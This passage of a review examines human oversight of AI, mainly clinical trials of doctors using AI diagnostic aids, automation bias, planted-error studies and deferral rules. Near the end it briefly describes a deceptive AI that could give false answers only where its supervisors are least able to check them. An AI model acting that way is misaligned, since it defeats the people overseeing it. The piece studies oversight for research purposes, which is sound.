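For the AI-alone arm, the researchers scored the same drafts that the physicians went on to edit, so the AI's score and the assisted score cover the same patients and the same AI output. The physicians raised the average score by 0.24, so they did more than approve the drafts. They cut the average length from 205 words to 93 and removed most of the AI's recommendations, such as advising every patient above a certain weight to join a weight-loss programme.

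Supervision worked here in the sense that a poor AI did no measurable damage to the reports. But the physicians had on average more than 16 years' experience with the test and could read the results themselves, so they may have written much the same reports without a draft. The AI did not make them more accurate, though their scores were already at 0.94 and had little room to improve. They rated it 1.7 out of 5 for reducing their workload.

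Only three physicians took part, so the trial is weak evidence about doctors in general. It also shows only that people who are much better than the AI can correct it, which is the reverse of sandwiching.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) gave doctors AI help that required no prompting. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of them, a separate AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. After each consultation, the doctor listed up to three diagnoses, and the researchers counted the case as correct if any of them was right.

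After statistical adjustment, doctors were right in 74.6% of consultations when they had the assistant and 62.3% when they didn't, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). But the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, and the researchers had chosen difficult cases. In an ordinary clinic, a search engine or a reference book might have provided some of the same benefit.

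The assistant also ran unseen during the other 120 consultations, which gave the researchers an AI-alone score for every case. The assisted doctors' odds of being correct (right answers per wrong answer) were 1.24 times the AI's, with an interval from 0.45 to 3.44. The assisted doctors could therefore have been much worse or much better than the AI, and Cusacovich and colleagues state that the result does not establish synergy.

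Even this AI-alone score depended on the doctor, because the assistant had only the information that the doctor got from the patient. A doctor who asked poor questions lowered the AI's score as well as their own. In consultations where doctors could see the assistant's suggested questions, those suggestions could have improved the information it received.

Running the AI unseen also helps measure over-reliance, because it shows how often doctors make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its advice. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). Only the difference of about 17 points could be due to the advice, and it was not statistically significant.

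The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how often doctors were right when the AI was wrong. The estimate assumes that whenever a doctor's first diagnosis and the AI's suggestion were both correct, they matched.

| Doctor's first diagnosis was right | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| When the AI was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
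| All consultations | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

On this estimate, the assistant led doctors to make more correct diagnoses when it was right and fewer when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in questions about AI safety. The estimate rests on small numbers and does not adjust for differences between doctors or cases, so the drop from 30% to 12% needs confirming in a larger trial.

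Cusacovich and colleagues report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. They treat this cautiously because they measured difficulty by how often the unassisted doctors got a case wrong. If those doctors were unlucky on a case, it counted as hard and the assistant seemed to help, while good luck had the opposite effect. A separate group of doctors could have rated the cases to avoid this problem.

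### Members of the public

Patients who consult a chatbot lack the knowledge to check its advice, so they resemble the participants in a sandwiching experiment more closely than doctors do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems they might have at home. The participants had to name conditions that could cause the problem and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the right answers in advance.

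Three groups each used a different language model. The control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a language model. People with a language model were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

The models did far better by themselves. Bean and colleagues gave each model the full description of each of the ten scenarios 60 times and asked the same questions. This AI-alone arm was much larger than those in the trials with physicians, although the researchers added it after registering their study plan. They also searched the chats for whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

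| Named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in its chat with the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by between 18 and 32 points before the participant had a right answer to accept or reject. In 16 of 30 sampled chats, the participant initially gave the model only part of the necessary information, and only seven of these participants added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

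At least another 31 points were lost between the chat and the final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant. They were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

The scoring exaggerates this second loss. An answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, however many wrong ones it also included, so longer lists had an advantage. A participant who copied every condition the model mentioned would have scored as well as the model did in the chat. The question about what to do is fairer because it allowed only one choice. On that question, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, and participants with a model were right at most 44.2% of the time. That is a shortfall of about 12 points instead of 60.

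Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the participant. These simulated participants chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, about the same as the models alone, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. An experimenter using only simulated participants would have missed most of the problem. The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios real people would find difficult, a reason to distrust oversight results that rely on simulated supervisors.

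### Patients in real clinics

These trials all scored what people wrote or said. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial that instead followed what happened to patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do (Michigan Public, 2026).

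The tool used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they typed and warn them of possible mistakes. Clinicians didn't have to write a prompt or decide when to ask for help. The control group used the same record system without the AI, according to ReachMD, a medical news service.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool covering 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The later randomised trial also found better notes and treatment plans in the AI group. But according to the medical reference service epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that was not significant.

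The better decisions may still have helped patients. Treatment failed for only about 100 patients in each group, and the margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, even before allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician. The AI could have prevented a fifth of the failures without the trial detecting it. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does.

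The result depended on the reference standard. The AI improved the quality of notes and plans but made no detectable difference to patients' health over two weeks. An oversight experiment that relies on experts' ratings of written answers could also show a benefit that another standard would not, particularly if the AI is good at writing answers that experts like to read.

The trial could not test for synergy because the AI never treated patients by itself. It received only the notes a clinician had written after talking to and examining each patient.

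### Finding where the accuracy goes

Assisted people can score below the AI alone for at least three reasons. They may prompt the AI badly and get worse answers than the researchers did. They may get good answers and override them. Or they may accept good answers but lose part of them when writing up their own, for example because they run out of time or omit details that earn points.

A trial with only the usual three arms can't separate these. Having the same blinded graders score the AI's replies to each participant would isolate the first. Suppose the AI scores 92% with the researchers' prompt, its replies to participants score 84%, and the participants' final answers score 76%. Prompting then accounts for 8 of the 16 points lost, including any the AI lost by echoing a participant's mistaken opinion.

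The other 8 points could come from overriding the AI or from careless transfer. A fourth arm would separate the two by giving participants an answer form already filled in with the AI's answer, which scores 92%, and letting them change it as they like. They wouldn't need to prompt the AI or copy anything, so any points they lost would come from their changes. If they scored 87%, overriding would account for about 5 of the 8 points on balance, and transfer would probably account for the other 3.

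The nerve-test trial came close to this design because its physicians edited a complete draft, but its AI was too weak for the trial to show whether doctors make good answers worse. A completed form also makes it easier to leave the AI's answer alone, so people might override it less than they would after a chat. The fourth arm would then underestimate how much harm overriding does.

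## Studies that show people wrong AI advice

An accurate AI makes few mistakes, so an ordinary trial gives researchers few chances to see how people react to them. Some researchers therefore write false advice and present it as the AI's, or pick cases that a real system got wrong. They then compare the decisions people make with the wrong advice to decisions made without advice, ideally on the same cases.

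The unaided decisions matter because cases the machine gets wrong may also be hard for people. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) studied eight experienced readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) who used software that marks suspicious areas. They recalled the woman for tests in 82% of the cancer cases where the software had marked the cancer and in 15% of those where it had not.

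Most of that 67-point gap may be due to how visible the cancers were rather than to the marks. Many of the cancers were found only years after the mammogram, and some were presumably hard to see on it. The software marked 94% of the cancers that doctors had found at the original screening, but only 17% of those found later. To measure the marks' effect, researchers need to know how often readers would recall the same women without the marks.

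### A monitor that helped on average

Skitka's flight-simulator experiment had an unaided group. Half the students had a monitor with 12 planted errors and half did without, while all of them steered continuously with a joystick. Splitting the 100 events by what the monitor did shows how an average can hide harm:

| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that it announced correctly | 94% right | 82% right |
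| 6 that it failed to announce | 59% noticed | 97% noticed |
| 6 on which it gave wrong instructions | 35% resisted | – |
| All 100 | 89% right | 84% right |

With the monitor, students gave about 11 more right responses on the events it announced correctly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. With fewer planted errors, the average would have looked better still, even if students had kept missing 41% of the events the monitor missed.

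The last row slightly favours the unaided group. Those students could not follow wrong instructions they never received, and the published totals add up only if the researchers counted all six events with wrong instructions as correct for them, even though they made errors on 18% of ordinary events. The experiment therefore has a real baseline for omission errors (missing what the machine misses) but not for commission errors (doing what it wrongly recommends).

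Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) report in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that students without the monitoring aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events the aid failed to announce, but across all 100 events the students with the aid did better.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. The first experiment had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many pilots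 would have made the mistake anyway.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms can mislead readers by leaving a cancer unmarked, as the flight monitor did by giving no alert. An earlier British trial compared 50 readers with and without such software and found no significant effect on their average accuracy. But the software missed only about 15 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how readers responded to its failures.

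In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 new cases. Half were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of those 30. On 11 it had marked only harmless areas, and on 9 nothing. Twenty readers from an earlier trial went through the cases with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned an unaided group, but this score was so low that they recruited 19 other readers to see the same cases without marks. Those readers recalled 68%.

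| Correct decisions | With the software | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers it marked correctly | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| Normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% | +5 |
| Normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% | +6 |

The difference is largest for the unmarked cancers, as expected from automation bias. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. Even with those six excluded, readers recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers with the software (33%) than without it (54%).

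However, the first group recalled fewer women in every row, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. The 9-point difference on correctly marked cancers is not statistically significant, but bad advice can't explain it. The first group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, since the researchers did not assign readers to groups at random. If that reluctance caused 9 points of each difference, missing marks would account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, and misplaced marks for about 4 of the 13.

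Readers also had some reason to trust the software when it left a case unmarked. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, only one or two of about ten unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, 9 of 27 were, and nobody told the readers that the software would do worse. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched unmarked films less carefully, while others saw something suspicious but were reassured by the missing mark. Alberdi et al. (2009) later warned that calling such errors "over-reliance" can lead people to favour remedies such as training, which don't address all the causes.

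In a recent experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues gave ten British breast-screening readers a commercial AI tool and recorded where they looked. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

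For those cancers, readers fixed their eyes on a point almost as often with the AI (0.44 times a second) as without it (0.47). This fits the idea that they saw an abnormality and then dismissed it, although the overall rate can't show whether they skipped the spot that mattered.

Surprisingly, readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal cases that the AI had flagged, up from 21% when they read alone. The tool attached a suspicion score to each mark, so a low score may have reassured them. But readers would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms if they had become less willing to recall women in the second round. Because everyone read without the AI first, the design can't fully separate the AI's effect from that of a second reading.

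### Helping weaker readers and hindering stronger ones

An effect can also disappear from the average when a tool helps some people and harms others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial, in which 50 readers each saw 180 cases with and without the software. They ranked readers by how well they told cancers from normal cases without the software, and cancers by how many readers missed them.

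With the software, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), a gain of about 32 correct recalls out of 1,980 decisions. The six strongest readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (interval 3.4 to 25.7), a loss of about 13 correct recalls out of 90 decisions.

The loss among the strongest readers is less certain than the interval suggests. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the effects. They also identified the six strongest readers from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so regression toward the mean would probably have lowered their aided scores anyway. Unaided, the six caught 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers caught 29%. Falling to the others' level would explain 11 points of the 14.5-point loss. Povyakalo and colleagues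 doubt that luck mattered much, because a reader's rank was only weakly related to the share of cancers they caught.

Readers are also inconsistent. In the same trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that about 28% of readers' decisions about whether to recall a woman differed between the two readings. Some of those changes would have happened without any software.

The reanalysis also shows that the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, where readers most needed help.

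In ordinary practice, false marks may matter more than missing ones. Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* describes a study of more than 429,000 mammograms by Fenton and colleagues. After screening centres introduced the software, readers raised significantly more false alarms, and biopsies rose by 20%. A comparison over time can't rule out the effect of other changes at those centres, but the software is a plausible cause. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, and in Gilbert and colleagues' study the software put at least one mark on 64% of normal mammograms, so even a slight tendency to follow marks would produce many false alarms. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no improvement in accuracy with the software in American screening practice.

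### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

These studies used cancers that real software had missed. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead used invented AI advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

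Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's size and experience. The last column below is calculated from the published results, assuming the figures for correct advice hold for the 28 correct suggestions among the 40.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong | Correct on all 40 |
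|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The radiologists never rated mammograms without advice, so the studies can't separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. Both contribute to the 60-point gap between about 80% accuracy with right advice and 20% with wrong advice, which people often describe as a fall in accuracy. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 50% alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points. If they would have scored 30%, which is possible after five months, the drop was 10 points. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder or easier than the rest, unless the researchers varied which ones received them.

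Without an unaided score, the study can't show whether experience reduces the harm from wrong advice. Suppose that inexperienced radiologists would have scored 40% alone and very experienced ones 80%. Wrong advice would then have lowered the first group's score by 20 points and the second's by about 35, although the second group still scored higher. The data do show that very experienced radiologists gave more right answers despite wrong advice. They also drifted less towards the suggestion when it was too pessimistic. The very experienced group had only five people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

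The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which established its credibility and probably made the radiologists more likely to accept its later errors. Someone with no prior opinion who saw ten right answers in a row could reasonably estimate the AI's accuracy at 11/12, or about 92%, using a standard formula that adds one success and one failure to the count. The AI was right on only 70% of the cases that followed, and an AI with that accuracy would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. The radiologists saw no answer key, so they could notice the drop only if they disagreed with the AI, and the inexperienced ones had little confidence in their own judgment when they disagreed. Their median rating was 9 out of 10 for the AI's accuracy and 2 out of 10 for their own skill.

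Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the 30% error rate far exceeds that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can follow wrong advice, but not how often they do so in a clinic.

An unaided baseline helps show whether wrong AI advice makes people less accurate or merely fails to help them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

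### Errors from language models

Sánchez describes a trial in which Qazi and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a language model's advice to physicians. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive either unaltered advice on six written cases or advice with serious errors in three of them. Physicians could decide when to consult the model. Those who received the erroneous advice reasoned less accurately.

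Random assignment makes this a fair comparison between good and bad advice on the same cases, but the control group received good advice rather than no advice. Suppose physicians would score 70% alone, 85% with good advice and 70% with bad advice. The trial would show a 15-point loss even though physicians with bad advice scored the same as they would have alone. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not fully protect these physicians, but not whether training helped.

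In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's real mistakes as the wrong advice. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis.

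| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnoses without help, so these rates overstate the AI's influence.

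Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last row doesn't support this very well, because radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. More of the advantage probably came from the cases GPT-4 got right. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a short answer. If every radiologist followed it on the extra case, that would account for 5 of the 7 percentage points between the two groups.

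The researchers also analysed only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, radiologists no longer did better with the reasoning, scoring 94% with it and 96% with the list. But this check excludes the cases where the formats differed most, and radiologists still did better with the reasoning in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. Showing the reasoning therefore plausibly helps, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does so by exposing errors.

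In this study, radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses gave GPT-4's wrong first choice more than twice as often as those who saw a short answer, even though doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The two groups saw partly different errors, seven with the list and five with the short answer, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

### Rejecting right advice

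Planted-error studies draw attention to over-reliance, but their results also show under-reliance. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating about 20% of the time when the suggestion was right. Compared with accepting every suggestion, this lowered their accuracy on the 40 test cases by about 14 percentage points, while overriding wrong suggestions raised it by only 6. These radiologists looked like the most gullible group, but they would have scored 70% instead of 62% by following every suggestion. Very experienced radiologists lost about 12 points and gained about 14, so their accuracy roughly matched that of the supposed AI.

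Readers of mammograms reject correct advice too. In Gilbert and colleagues' study, readers did not recall 18% of the women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. The researchers had trained them over two months to dismiss false marks, using practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%. The readers learned this well, clearing 93% of the normal cases that had marks. When software raises so many false alarms, readers practically have to ignore it most of the time, and they will dismiss some correct marks as well.

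Agarwal and colleagues found in an experiment that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. The radiologists also double-counted evidence that both they and the AI had, as people do in Amin and colleagues' model. Radiologists therefore both follow bad advice and discount good advice, so making people more sceptical of all advice may reduce the first error but increase the second.

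### Error rate, warnings, order and experience

People seem to rely on an AI less when they think it errs more, but not reliably. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the monitor erred more often tended to make fewer errors themselves. Yet students believed on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were, and still followed about two thirds of the wrong ones. They were also busy steering, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention.

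Frequent planted errors may make people look more vigilant than they would be in practice. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a larger share of disease as it becomes rarer. If the same is true of AI errors, a supervisor who catches half the mistakes of an AI that errs on 30% of cases might catch a smaller share from one that errs on 1%. The error rate can therefore affect people's behaviour as well as the average score.

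General warnings do little to stop people from following wrong advice. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three briefings. Some were told that they could check the monitor's instructions, some that they must, and some were also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of six wrong instructions. Only the explanation of errors made a significant difference, and it did not reduce omission errors. Neither displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction nor adding a second crew member had any effect.

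This pattern makes sense because an instruction on the screen gives people something to check, but when the machine shows nothing, they have to monitor everything themselves. Training aimed at bad advice may therefore not help people catch problems the machine misses. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each AI output, explaining how the system reasons and making users feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment did not test any of these.

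Asking people to decide before they see the advice seems to shift errors from over-reliance towards under-reliance. In four of Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical studies, clinicians who had recorded a diagnosis first mostly kept it, right or wrong, when the AI disagreed. Telling people to look first may not be enough. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the films before looking at the software's marks, but they recorded their decision only at the end and could still be swayed.

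Experience can either reduce or increase the harm from wrong advice. Experts can more easily see that advice is wrong, which helps explain why Dratsch's most experienced radiologists scored better. But experts would also have got more of the cases right alone, so wrong advice can turn more of their correct answers into errors. That could be why the strongest readers in Povyakalo and colleagues' reanalysis were the ones the software seemed to hinder. The problem is not limited to AI advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

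### Planted errors and persuasive mistakes

An AI's own mistakes may be harder to catch than errors planted by researchers. The students in the flight simulator had gauges that were always right, so every wrong instruction contradicted something on the screen. A supervisor judging a research plan from a stronger AI may have nothing so reliable to check it against. Real mistakes are also concentrated in difficult cases, as they were with the mammography software, whereas researchers can plant an error in a case that an attentive person would find easy.

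Planted errors are usually shown with nobody to defend them, as the wrong ratings were in Dratsch's experiment with radiologists, whereas a language model can argue for its mistakes. But a planted error may be easier to catch in a conversation, because a model told to give a wrong answer may not defend it consistently. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the AI sometimes abandoned even errors it had not been told to make during the chat.

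Assigned consultancy avoids part of this problem by instructing the model to argue for the wrong answer throughout. If judges first answer on their own, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the design becomes a planted-error experiment with a persuasive adviser and an unaided baseline. But the researchers still choose which questions the AI gets wrong, whereas a deceptive AI could give false answers only to the questions its supervisors were least able to check.

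## Experiments and screening programmes that divide cases between human and AI

In most of the experiments so far, a person made the final decision on every case. Under deferral, the AI decides most cases and hands the rest to a person. People then spend their time on the cases where the AI is weakest, and they cannot overturn its correct answers on the cases it keeps. But the cases they receive are not a representative sample, which makes it easy to compare their scores with the wrong baseline.

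### How a deferral rule works

The AI gives each case an answer and a confidence score, such as the share of 50 repeated attempts that produced the same answer. If the score is above a threshold the researchers chose, the router accepts the AI's answer as final. Otherwise, a person decides.

Suppose an AI and a group of people separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI's confidence is above the threshold on 80 of them.

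| | 80 cases the AI keeps | 20 cases it hands over | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 76 right (95%) | 11 right (55%) | 87 right |
| People alone | 65 right (81%) | 13 right (65%) | 78 right |
| Deferral | 76 right | 13 right | 89 right |

Deferral scores 2 points higher than the AI alone. The gain is the share of cases handed over multiplied by the people's lead on those cases: 0.2 × (65% − 55%) = 2 points. People can therefore improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are overall, as long as they are more accurate on the cases they receive. If they had got only 10 of those 20 cases right, deferral would have scored 86, one point below the AI.

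People scored 78% on all the questions but 65% on the 20 they received, because questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. Suppose the experimenters give people some help with the 20, and they get 14 right, or 70%. The help raised their score by 5 points, since unaided people scored 65% on the same questions. Comparing 70% with 78% would wrongly suggest that the help lowered their score by 8 points. The AI's score for comparison is likewise its 55% on those 20 questions, not its 87% on all of them.

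The effect can be large. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, unaided people were right on 49.9% of all 952 test questions but on 28.4% of the 122 where the AI was least confident. The AI scored 68.9% on the full set and 37.7% on the 122. People who saw the AI's top two suggestions scored 38.3% on the 122. This is 12 points below the unaided score on the full set but 10 points above the unaided score on the same questions.

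### Learning when to hand over

Low confidence shows that the AI may be wrong, but handing over the case doesn't help if the person would be wrong too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) addressed this with "learning to defer". Its model also learns from the decision-maker's past answers, so it can keep a difficult case that the person would handle even worse. The combined decisions were more accurate than with a model that handed over the same share of cases but chose them only by its own uncertainty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave a way to train one model both to answer and to defer. The number of errors the pair makes is hard to minimise directly, so the method minimises an easier substitute that, with enough data, leads to the same best solution.

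Both methods require training the AI itself, which a hospital usually can't do with a commercial product. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed at Google that leaves the AI unchanged and learns only when the clinician should decide instead. It needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate at each score. Typically the AI decides when its score is very low or very high, and the clinician decides in between.

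The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. In the table, specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
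| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the usual two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the setup where CoDoC could defer to the usual two readers, it found about as many cancers as those readers did alone, raised fewer false alarms, and cut the average number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues put the reduction in false alarms at 25%, but the specificities in the table give about 20% (from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%).

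Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5 points with three of them, without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but brought no clear improvement with the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule would have helped with those two, the researchers fitted a very flexible one directly to the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even that rule barely beat the AI, so no rule based on the AI's confidence could have achieved much. Anyone who already has human and AI answers to the same cases can run this check before paying for a deferral experiment.

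### Why old decisions are not enough

For the cases CoDoC would have deferred, the researchers used decisions that readers had made years earlier in routine screening, so no one ever decided a case after CoDoC had deferred it. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe the research as "purely theoretical".

Replaying old decisions in this way assumes that people would decide a case the same way if the AI had deferred it to them. But they might look harder because they expect a difficult case, or try to guess why the AI deferred. They would also see a different mix of cases. Fewer than 2% of the women in the British test had cancer, but the proportion would probably be higher among those the AI didn't clear, and people tend to catch more of a disease when they see it more often.

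Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the effect of the message people see with a deferred case. They asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs, all of which the AI had deferred. Each photograph came with one of four messages, assigned at random.

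| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.4% |
| Both | about 58.9% |

The last two figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues published. Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, perhaps because they concentrated harder. Adding the AI's prediction removed most of that gain. The prediction did the most harm when it was wrong and appeared without the deferral message. People were then right only 41.9% of the time, compared with an average of 50.6% under the other messages.

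The gain of 3.5 points may not carry over to a working system. Participants saw photographs both with and without the message, so they may have saved their effort for those marked as deferred. In a working system, every photograph they received would have been deferred. Participants had also learned about the AI and practised with it beforehand, so the condition with no message was not quite a human-alone arm.

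Bondi and colleagues report that people who saw only the deferral message were right on 61.9% of photographs, compared with 50% for the AI. But the researchers had picked the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. Across all the deferred photographs in the test data, the AI was right on 57.7%, which leaves people a much smaller lead. A general human baseline would also be misleading here, because individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of a broader set of photographs from the same project, far more than the 61.9% people managed in the experiment.

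A deferral message can also do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the AI withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The results below cover only the diagnoses that the AI would have withheld, so all three rows concern the same kind of case.

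| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the 7-point fall in overall accuracy was not. Replaying the decisions made without AI would have given an estimated accuracy of 62%, when the actual accuracy was 55%.

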